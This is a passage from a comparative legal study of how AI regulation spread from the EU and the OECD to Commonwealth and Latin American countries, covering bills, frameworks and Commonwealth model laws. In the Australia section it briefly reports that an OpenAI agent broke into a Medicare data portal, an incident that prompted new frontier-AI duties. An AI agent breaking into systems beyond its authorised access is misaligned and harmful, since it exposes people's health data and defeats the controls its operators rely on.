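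In 2025, Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA found few countries copying the Act. Peru had passed laws that echo it, and she counted only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill had already died that January. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan had chosen lighter approaches. South Korea's law used the EU's vocabulary of risk but left out the Act's heavy checks before launch and capped fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the wider European Economic Area it takes over most single market law anyway.

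Four of the six countries with lighter approaches have common law, while Peru and Brazil have civil law, so legal family may have an effect. There are too few countries to conclude much more, and Switzerland and Japan do not fit the pattern. Bologa also named no African country, although many African governments are only now starting to draft AI rules.

She blames the Act's complexity, its timing ahead of international agreements and the cost of compliance before launch. On cost, she writes that start-ups must pay auditors, but most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. Almada adds that some governments lack the expertise to run such a law, and that others avoid the EU's model because they want rules of their own.

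### The 2026 postponement

In July 2026 the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the amending law are that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the system for conformity assessment. The EU could not get these institutions ready in two years despite decades of experience in product safety, so a country starting without them would probably need longer.

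The delay gives governments that were modelling bills on the EU text less to learn from. They can study the bans, which have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models. But nobody will know before 2028 how well the rules for high-risk systems work, and these make up most of the Act. Opponents of an EU-style bill can now point out that the EU found its own rules more burdensome than expected. Exporters such as the Nairobi firm have sixteen more months to comply, so for now they have less reason to lobby for matching rules at home. The change is only a few months old, and governments seldom shelve a bill for a single reason, so its effect will be hard to separate from those of American pressure and industry lobbying.

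Bills that copied the 2024 text are also partly out of date. The EU has narrowed its definition of a safety component because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must still take measures to support such learning. Since 2 December 2026, two new bans have applied to AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and to those that produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Abreu Advogados. A bill that still has the old definition and only the eight original bans probably derives from the 2024 text, much as Ghana's rules on "exempt manual data" point to a British Act that had already changed.

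## AI rules in the larger Commonwealth countries and the Commonwealth's model laws

Drafters in Canada, Britain, Australia, India, Singapore and New Zealand have been able to read the EU's AI rules in English since the Commission proposed them in 2021. None of the six has passed a general AI law, but their abandoned bills, guidelines and recent announcements show which texts officials were using. Research on company law would predict that these countries used one another's texts.

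The table separates general AI rules from rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| Country | General AI rules | Frontier AI rules | Main outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill of 2022, died in January 2025 | Voluntary code of 2023 | EU, OECD, US federal guidance |
| Britain | Principles for existing regulators | Testing powers sought in a cyber security bill | OECD |
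| Australia | Guardrails proposed in 2024, then dropped; new standards planned | Duties announced in November 2026 | EU and Canada in 2024, perhaps the EU and US states in 2026 |
| India | Guidelines of 2025 | None | Mostly domestic |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks since 2019 | Voluntary guidance | Its own work, later matched to US guidance |
| New Zealand | Strategy of 2025 | None | OECD |

### Canada

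The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, in the same bill as the privacy reform that would have let people ask for an explanation of automated decisions. AIDA covered "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or bias, keep records, publish a plain description of the system and notify the minister if the system was likely to cause serious harm.

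In a companion paper of March 2023, the government wrote that it had designed the bill's risk-based approach to fit the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles on AI and a voluntary US federal framework for managing AI risks. Neither Britain nor Australia had an AI bill for it to borrow from.

Canada's bill moved closer to the EU text in November 2023, when the innovation minister sent a parliamentary committee his planned amendments. They brought the definition of AI closer to the OECD's, added duties for general-purpose systems and listed seven classes of high-impact system. Five of the classes, covering employment, access to services, biometrics, courts and policing, overlap with the EU's eight high-risk areas. Canada added health care and the moderation of online content, and left out education, critical infrastructure and migration.

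AIDA created crimes, such as making an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, rather than adopting the EU's list of banned practices or its product safety system. Canada's provinces control most private law, so the drafters presented AIDA as a law on trade between provinces and countries, much as the EU had to present its Act as a law on the single market. This deeper similarity probably did not come from copying.

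Critics objected that the bill left too much to regulations and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also police it. The committee was still working through the text when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, which killed all unfinished government bills. AIDA's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether EU-style rules suit a common law country.

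Softer measures took the federal bill's place. Companies that build advanced generative AI had been able to sign a voluntary code since September 2023, and the government opened an AI safety institute in November 2024. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. That October the Senate authorised its Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology to study the effects of AI, including on privacy and safety. Quebec's rule on automated decisions never depended on the federal bill and still applies.

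### Britain

Britain decided in 2023 to give its existing regulators a set of principles instead of writing an AI law. *Governance of AI*, a House of Commons committee report, lists five: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress", meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. The first four closely follow the OECD's 2019 principles. Australia's ethics principles, also from 2019, include "contestability", but the OECD's principles also call for people to be able to challenge an AI system's output, so Britain need not have taken the idea from Australia.

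The UK's Labour government, elected in 2024, promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but no bill has appeared yet. A witness complained to a parliamentary committee that the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which would leave out systems such as ChatGPT.

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for much more. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a law that would sort AI systems by risk, put duties on companies throughout the supply chain and prohibit some uses outright. It mentions subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as candidates for prohibition.

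The EU AI Act has the same structure and also uses the phrase "subliminal techniques". But the committee wants some high-risk systems to need approval before use, whereas the EU lets most providers assess their own. It also wants a single AI regulator, whereas the EU divides the work among many authorities. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach was fit for purpose. The committee seems to have used the EU's categories as a starting point rather than copying them.

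The government has not accepted the proposal. Its reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. The compact would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI. He set no date for a British bill.

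Ministers also fear losing access to American models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned on the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The higher EU rate gives Reynolds some support. But Britain had no AI law, so something else must explain the delays there, perhaps its data protection or online safety rules.

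Smith criticises a clause that the government added to a cyber security bill in October 2026. It would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The bill could cover a model because an energy company or data centre relied on it. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. The government has argued against a British AI law while seeking some powers over foreign developers. This fits *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), which reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

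### Australia

Australia has changed its approach twice. In September 2024 the government published a plan for ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and three ways to impose them, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The government could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would change them together, or pass a single AI act.

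The ten guardrails closely track the EU's duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, record keeping and human oversight. The tenth requires "conformity assessments", which is the EU's term and one of the stronger signs of copying. One guardrail, which would have let people challenge an AI system's use or results, comes from elsewhere. The EU AI Act does not generally provide for such challenges, but Australia's 2019 principles did. The government's paper also compared the uses that the EU and Canada treated as high-risk.

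In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's report, reviews AI policy in Australia and overseas. Barry Sookman's *AI regulation in Australia opportunities and challenges* (2024), a commentary by a Canadian technology lawyer, finds that the recommendations have much in common with Canada's amended AIDA. Both would have created one central framework for high-risk AI across the economy. Since Canada had openly aligned AIDA with the EU Act, an Australian statute on these lines could have brought in EU ideas through another Commonwealth country, as Singapore's competition law did through Britain. The similarity alone does not show whether Australians took these ideas from Canada or directly from the EU.

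Australia then dropped the idea. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute. The institute would test AI systems and advise existing regulators, according to *Keep Australians safe*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This was close to the British arrangement, and Britain's institute had the same name when it opened in 2023. But the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up similar bodies since then, so Australia had several examples to draw on.

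The second change came in July 2026. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a move from voluntary to mandatory standards, with legislation expected early in 2027. *Office of AI*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says that a new office, set up on 15 July, will design the standards and prepare the law. The standards will cover copyright and large data centres' use of energy and water, subjects that the EU Act barely addresses or leaves to other laws.

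In September the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The breach cannot explain the July decision, which came before the government knew of it, but it clearly shaped what followed. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee advised in October that independent experts should work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's strategy chief told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

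Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced duties for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia on 10 November 2026. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls at every stage and notify the government of incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator will be able to impose large penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds risk assessments and regular disclosures about each company's "safety and security framework". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

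Two weeks later the parliamentary committee published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* presents them as an independent Australian course, but the design of the frontier duties is less distinctive than that suggests.

### India, Singapore and New Zealand

India's IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now, because existing statutes cover most risks and Parliament can amend them where they fall short. The guidelines rest on seven principles adapted from a report for India's central bank on AI in finance, so their main source was Indian. In February 2026, the government required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video by amending its existing rules for online platforms.

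Spamann used the foreign law in company law treatises to judge where company lawyers looked for ideas. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a textbook anchored in Indian law, offers similar evidence for AI. Its chapter on AI regulation has separate sections on the EU, the United States and China, but none on Britain or any other Commonwealth country. One textbook proves little, but it contrasts with Indian company law treatises of the early 2000s, which drew their foreign law almost entirely from the common law world.

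Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, before the EU and OECD texts, so it could not have copied them at first. The framework gives companies voluntary advice on matters such as how much human involvement a decision needs. Singapore followed it with testing software in 2022, a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents, which act with little supervision, in January 2026. In 2023 it published a table matching its testing criteria to the US federal framework, so that a company could satisfy both. Singapore put off permanent law on AI, as it did with its trial rules for self-driving vehicles.

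In its AI strategy, published in July 2025, New Zealand promises a light-touch approach based on the OECD's principles and existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection.

Britain, India, New Zealand and, for a time, Australia all decided that existing law was enough to govern AI. Legal tradition is one possible explanation, since common law judges can extend negligence law to cover a faulty AI system without new legislation. But Japan, a civil law country, also chose a light approach, while Canada, mostly a common law country, drafted an AI bill. Governments that want investment from AI companies also have a reason to avoid new statutes, whatever their legal tradition. And because these decisions produced no statutes, there is no distinctive wording to compare for signs of copying.

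### A common template for frontier AI

The proposals for frontier AI have more in common than the general rules do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares California's law SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These texts call for companies to publish a safety plan, often with parts removed, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Nearly all also require security measures, such as protection against model theft. Many require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York's case.

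Australia's duties match this list item by item. Its requirement of independent evaluation goes further than California's law, which only requires companies to disclose whether outsiders tested a model. The EU code expects outside evaluation in most cases. It also calls the company's plan a "Safety and Security Framework", the phrase that appears in White's account of the Australian duties. This is weak evidence of copying, because the words are ordinary and the account is a news report. Finding the same phrase in the bill itself would be better evidence.

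Several of the same items appear in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report says Britain has no legal framework for frontier AI and identifies ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to stop a model's release. It came out on 18 November, but the committee had approved it by 10 November, the day of Albanese's announcement, so it could not have copied the Australian plan. Both more likely drew on the American and European texts and reacted to the same incidents.

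Proposals in both countries also use an older common law idea, the duty of care, which is the basis of the English law of negligence. The British committee suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, and Australia's Attorney-General's Department lists a legislated "Digital Duty of Care" for AI companies among the government's priorities. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already imposes duties of this kind on online platforms. If Australia enacts such a duty for AI, British legislation will be the most likely model, so legal tradition could still influence its AI rules.

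The governments cooperate, but only loosely. Britain's and America's cyber security agencies published guidelines for building secure AI systems in 2023. Tech Newsday's *Canada, U.S. sign international guidelines for safe AI development* lists the other countries that endorsed them, including Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Nigeria, but also Chile, Japan and much of continental Europe. The list does not include India. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa where policy specialists discussed a coalition of medium-sized powers, perhaps led by Canada. Some participants no longer trusted the United States to act in good faith on AI safety.

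Britain has meanwhile continued to collect voluntary promises from AI companies. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles in December 2026, two months after King Charles had invited them to Dumfries House in Scotland. Burnham chose the G20 as the forum for a binding agreement between governments. The G20 includes five Commonwealth countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, India and South Africa) but not New Zealand or Singapore. So a shared approach to frontier AI is forming among countries that have AI companies, research institutes or a recent scare, whatever their legal family.

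### How the Commonwealth writes model laws

The Commonwealth also has an organised way to spread legal texts. The process usually begins when its law ministers, who meet every two years, ask the Secretariat for help with a problem. Member countries then nominate experts to negotiate a draft, often with academic advisers, and the ministers adopt the result.

A model law can bring rules from one legal family into another, as the Commonwealth's model law on computer crime did. According to Digital Watch's *Commonwealth model law is adopted*, ministers raised the issue in Trinidad in 1999, and an expert group wrote a draft based on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. Ministers approved the final version in St Vincent in 2002. Most members of the Council of Europe have civil law, but the Commonwealth drafters rewrote the treaty's offences in the common law style.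 For example, the convention requires countries to punish intentional damage to data, while the model law also punishes reckless damage, a category that English criminal law has long used.

Tonga passed a computer crime law in 2003 and Barbados did so in 2005. Both laws use the model law's headings "Interfering with data" and "Illegal devices" for offences that the convention calls "data interference" and "misuse of devices". Both also cover recklessness. Their drafters therefore used the Commonwealth text or a law derived from it. Tonga joined the convention only in 2017. These rules spread in much the same way as the French limit on automated decisions, which reached Ghana in British wording.

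### Data, trade and stablecoins

There is less evidence of the later model laws' influence. At a meeting in Mauritius in November 2022, law ministers unanimously adopted model provisions on data protection after four years of work. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth ministers adopt new model law to strengthen data protection rules* (2022) names two expert advisers, Orla Lynskey and Judith Rauhofer, who both taught at British universities and specialised in European data protection law. The provisions define consent, set rules on sending data abroad, and offer countries alternatives to choose from. European ideas could therefore spread again through a Commonwealth text.

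By 2022 most of the larger Commonwealth members already had data protection laws. Nigeria passed its Act seven months after the Commonwealth ministers' meeting and took its rule on automated decisions from the GDPR. In its announcement, the Commonwealth Secretariat did not name any country that planned to use the model law. Its wording is more likely to appear in the data protection laws that Botswana and Malawi passed in 2024.

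*Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes a model law that the Commonwealth adopted in September 2025. It replaces a 2002 model on electronic transactions and combines several model laws by UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, on subjects such as digital signatures and electronic shipping documents. One of the UNCITRAL texts, from 2024, covers automated contracting, including contracts that AI systems make without a person checking each step. The Commonwealth therefore already has a model that concerns one part of AI law, although its source is the UN.

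Canada's history suggests how the trade model might fare. Every Canadian province has a version of UNCITRAL's first text on electronic commerce, from 1996. Quebec passed its own statute, and the other provinces enacted the text through a uniform act that a Canadian body wrote in 1999. Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's later models. Over 100 jurisdictions use the 1996 text, so a Commonwealth country with a similar statute could have taken it from the UN, a neighbour or the Commonwealth's 2002 version.

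The Secretariat also produced a model law on virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, in 2024 and one on stablecoins in 2026. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The stablecoin model is too recent for a lack of copies to mean much. Some members with large financial industries passed laws before either model was published. The Bahamas, for example, passed its law on digital assets in 2020.

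### An AI model law?

Law ministers and officials from 34 member countries met in Nadi, Fiji, from 9 to 12 February 2026. They want the Commonwealth to lead on AI by writing common principles, guidance and "model frameworks" for its members, according to the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's *Strengthening the Rule of Law for a Resilient Future* (2026). A "model framework" could be a checklist or a set of policy options rather than a draft statute.

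Islands Business' *Commonwealth creates model laws for global AI regulation* reports that the Secretariat has finished its model laws on digital assets and stablecoins and is turning to AI at the ministers' request. Luis Franceschi, then an assistant secretary-general, said the work would build on the Commonwealth's "unique common law heritage", which lets members share legal materials. That heritage is weaker in Mozambique, Gabon and Togo, whose officials would have to fit a common law draft into a civil law system. Another official, Elizabeth Macharia, said countries could save money by learning from one another's rules. The Commonwealth's website now collects those rules on one page.

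No draft AI model law seems to have appeared since. The Commonwealth's (2026) summary of the November leaders' meeting in Antigua and Barbuda concentrates on trade and investment and does not mention AI. The computer crime model law took three years and the data protection provisions took four. At that pace, an AI model law begun in Fiji would be ready in 2029 or 2030.

The Commonwealth Secretariat (2024) already offers a faster kind of help through StrategusAI, a tool for drafting AI policies that it built with the chipmaker Intel and launched in August 2024. Officials choose from a set of existing documents and add their own country's, and the software combines them into a draft. The Secretariat planned to test the tool in Fiji and Brunei before offering it to all members. It estimated that consultants charge between $250,000 and $1.5 million for a single policy or strategy, so small governments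 have good reason to try the tool. Rwanda, which has a civil law inheritance, championed the project. The choice of documents may shape a draft more than the legal training of the official using the tool, and a selection heavy on EU texts will produce a draft that relies heavily on them.

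## AI laws and bills in Latin America

Most Latin American countries have civil law, and nearly all except Brazil legislate in Spanish. Research on company law suggests that they would draw their AI rules from several sources rather than only from the EU, even though most EU members also have civil law. Latin American drafters of company law combined European and American sources and borrowed from neighbouring countries.

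Peru and El Salvador have passed AI laws. Brazil and Chile have had detailed bills before their congresses for more than two years, and both bills have run into trouble.

### Brazil's Bill 2338

In September 2021 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed the country's first AI bill, a short text of principles that borrowed little from the EU and defined AI much as the OECD did. Critics found it too vague, and in 2022 the Senate appointed 18 jurists to write a replacement. They delivered a report of more than 900 pages that December, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced their draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

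The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned systems of "excessive" risk, those that manipulate people with subliminal techniques, exploit the weaknesses of particular groups, or let public authorities score citizens on their behaviour. It then set strict limits on live biometric identification in public places. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered the same four subjects in the same order. Its ban on social scoring also applied only to public authorities, a limit that the EU later dropped. The draft's definition of AI referred to "machine learning and/or logic and knowledge representation", which closely follows wording that EU governments were discussing in 2022. The jurists therefore worked from unfinished EU texts.

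Most of the 14 high-risk uses in Brazil's bill, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control, are also on the EU's list. The jurists added self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU covers through its laws on the safety of cars and medical devices. A Brazilian law could not rely on those EU laws.

Other parts of the bill came from elsewhere. The Brazilian draft opened with a list of rights for people affected by AI systems, while the 2021 EU proposal gave them none. People could learn that they were dealing with an AI system, ask for an explanation, and contest decisions that had legal effects on them or significantly affected their interests. The description of those decisions comes from European data protection law, which Brazil had already drawn on in 2018. The maximum fine, R$50 million (about €8 million) or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, is the same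 as in Brazil's data protection law. The draft also required an "algorithmic impact assessment" of high-risk systems. The EU proposal had no such duty, but in 2019 Canada's federal government had introduced assessments with that name for its own automated decisions.

### What the Senate changed

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill on 10 December 2024 after more than a year of committee work. By then the EU had finished its AI Act, and the senators had made similar changes to their own text. They adopted a definition of AI like the one the OECD and the EU now share, and added a ban on systems that predict crimes from a person's profile and duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They left out the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, above which a model is presumed to pose that risk.

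Brazil's bill also goes beyond the EU AI Act in places. It would ban autonomous weapons, which the EU Act does not cover, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The EU added a similar ban on such systems only in 2026, though nothing suggests that it was following Brazil. Developers would also have to disclose which copyrighted works they used for training and pay the owners, whereas the EU Act requires a summary of the training data and a policy on respecting copyright.

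Brazil's 2023 AI bill let the government choose a regulator. The Senate gave the job to the data protection authority, which would coordinate a system of existing regulators for banking, health, telecommunications and other sectors.

Other changes weakened the bill. Suppliers no longer had to assess a system's risk before launch unless it was a general-purpose or generative system. The ordinary rules of the civil and consumer codes replaced strict liability for harm from high-risk systems. An earlier Senate draft had classed social media recommendation algorithms as high-risk, but the rapporteur removed them from that category days before the vote to win over opposition senators. CEPA attributes the weaker rules on high-risk systems to pressure from industry.

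Suppose a supermarket chain in Recife uses one program to rank job applicants and another to decide which customers get discounts. Under the Senate's text, hiring is a high-risk use, so a rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. Brazil's data protection law does not guarantee human review, because the president vetoed that guarantee in 2019. A customer who never gets a discount would have fewer rights. The 2023 draft would have let him ask for an explanation, but the Senate limited that right to people affected by high-risk systems.

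### Two years in the Chamber

The bill has made little progress since. In June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, had ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, and Motta wanted a deal with the Senate first because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate. In July, the Chamber put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to comply with the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign.

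By October the Chamber had attached 37 other bills to the main one, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Deputies have also begun to advance narrower AI bills. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's science committee approved a bill on AI consumers' rights that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination. The same committee backed an amendment to Brazil's 2014 internet law that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. If this continues, Brazil could end up with several of the main bill's rights but no general AI law.

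### Peru

Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own. The law is short and, according to its title, meant to promote AI for economic and social development. It describes an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which is the OECD's 2019 definition in Spanish. The OECD had opened membership talks with Peru in 2022, so the Peruvian government had a reason to follow OECD texts. The law lists principles, including risk-based security standards, but puts hardly any duties on companies.

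Peru's government set out the duties in a regulation of September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. A Peruvian employer who uses AI to recruit or dismiss staff must provide human oversight, keep records and be open about how the algorithm works, according to Deslandes's (2026) International Bar Association article, *Artificial intelligence*. The EU Act also classes AI used for recruitment or dismissal as high-risk.

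The regulation follows the EU less closely in its details. Its bans cover some of the same subjects as the EU's, such as manipulation and live biometric identification, but also cover autonomous lethal capability in civilian life. It does not require conformity assessments or set its own scale of fines. A digital government office under the prime minister supervises compliance, and companies have between one and four years to comply, depending on their sector.

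Peru therefore borrowed text from the OECD in 2023 and categories from the EU in 2025. A study of the statute alone would miss the EU's influence. CEPA counts a second AI law in Peru, probably the April 2025 amendment that made the use of AI an aggravating factor in some crimes. It adds that analysts doubt whether Peru has the means to enforce its rules.

### Chile

Chile first considered a stricter approach than the EU's, which relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems. A bill that deputies introduced in April 2023 would have created a national AI commission and a procedure for authorising AI systems, according to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026).

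Chilean President Gabriel Boric's government sent Congress a bill in May 2024, and deputies merged it with an earlier one (Centro de Políticas Públicas UC, *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, 2025). The government's text dropped the earlier bill's requirement for prior authorisation and let companies classify their own systems. It left the list of high-risk uses to a later regulation, to be written on the advice of a technical council, and gave enforcement to a new data protection agency.

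Chile's AI bill is one of the best-supported cases of copying in the region. The Senate says that the EU AI Act inspired it, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. The bill has four levels of risk and covers providers, "implementers", importers and distributors, the same chain of companies as in EU product law. The fines are Chilean in form, capped at 20,000 monthly tax units (about €1.3 million) regardless of a company's turnover.

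Chile's drafters took the bans in their 2024 bill from the version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The bill listed manipulation, exploiting weaknesses, sorting people by biometric data, social scoring, live biometric identification, bulk scraping of faces and reading emotions. The Parliament's version has the same order, with two more items, while the final Act has a different order. The Chilean ban on reading emotions also covered policing and border control, as the Parliament's did, whereas the final Act bans the practice only at work and in schools. Brazil's jurists had used earlier drafts of the EU law.

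José Antonio Kast, a conservative, became president of Chile in March 2026. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had called Boric's AI bill "incongruous" and objected to its basis in European law, which she said centred on preventing risks and on bans. She wanted to learn from the United States and Singapore, which she thought were better at attracting investment. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

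In October Lincolao was preparing a replacement text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was false and that fear paralyses. Her draft also met resistance inside the government. The finance ministry and the president's advisers were among those who objected, in some cases to a tax break that would have let technology companies write off their investments immediately, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

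In early November, the Senate's science committee voted unanimously in principle to legislate on the basis of the existing bill, without waiting for the government's replacement. It set 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its replacement that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe a framework law that lets companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state's own use of AI, and leaves penalties to other laws. It leaves tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. The Senate must now choose between the existing EU-style bill and the replacement, which rejects that model, or combine them.

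Chile's deputies are also working on a narrower bill against deepfakes, which would recognise a "right to digital integrity". They approved it in general by 128 votes in July, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

### El Salvador and Colombia

El Salvador's AI law of early 2025 is entirely about promoting the technology. It creates a national AI agency under the presidency, supports testing and open-source development, and protects developers from liability when others misuse their models. It does not classify systems by risk. Its title, a law "for the promotion of" AI and technologies, resembles that of a 2023 Salvadoran law that exempted technology companies from taxes for 15 years, so its closest model is the country's own policy of attracting foreign technology firms. Legal family does not explain why the law differs from Peru's,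 because both countries have Spanish-style civil law.

Colombia's government bill shows more EU influence. The science ministry first drafted a resolution to set up an expert committee (MinCiencias, *Por la cual se crea el Comité de Expertos de Alto Nivel*, 2024). In March 2025 the government showed legislators a draft AI law. The two ministries in charge said that it combined many bills already before Congress and that Colombia could not fall short of international rules (MinTIC y MinCiencias, 2025). A press account, El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas*, attributes the approach to risk in the May 2025 version (MinCiencias, *Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, 2025) to the EU AI Act. It also notes a national supervisory authority and a plan to help workers through the transition.

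The ministry's own guide, MinCiencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025), describes the bill as adaptive and favourable to innovation. In December 2025, the legislators responsible for the bill recommended approving it (Congreso de Colombia, *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate*, 2025). Colombia has since elected a new Congress, and parties have introduced their own proposals. In August 2026, for instance, Centro Democrático (2026) justified a bill on AI and work with the prediction that AI could eliminate or drastically change up to half of all jobs.

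### Applying the markers

The table applies the signs of copying from the EU Act to each text.

| Text | Signs of the EU Act | Main departures |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bill of 2023 | Bans in the order of the 2021 proposal, definition from 2022 drafts | Rights and fines from data protection law |
| Brazil, Senate text of 2024 | "Systemic risk", ban on predicting crimes from profiles | Payment for copyrighted works, ban on autonomous weapons |
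| Peru, law of 2023 | None | OECD definition, almost no duties |
| Peru, regulation of 2025 | Banned and high-risk uses | No conformity assessment or fines of its own |
| Chile, bill of 2024 | Bans in the European Parliament's order, importers and distributors | Self-classification, fines not tied to turnover |
| Chile, text of December 2026 | None evident | No prior authorisation, penalties left to other laws |
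| El Salvador, law of 2025 | None | Promotion of industry, protection of developers |
| Colombia, bill of 2025 | Approach to risk | Plan for workers, material from local bills |

None of these countries adopted the EU's notified bodies or a mark like the CE mark. They copied the Act's lists of banned and risky uses, which drafters can put straight into a bill, but not its product safety system, which each country would have to build. Copying selectively makes the transplant effect less likely than copying the whole Act would, but it leaves the new duties without technical standards that explain how to meet them.

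### How the texts arrived

The training of Brazil's drafters fits the pattern that Spamann found in company law. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the judge who chaired the commission of jurists, has a doctorate from Frankfurt. Laura Schertel Mendes, its rapporteur, earned hers in Berlin, and Claudia Lima Marques, a consumer law scholar on the commission, in Heidelberg. Germany had no AI statute to copy, but lawyers who read German and follow European legal debates would naturally look at the EU's drafts.

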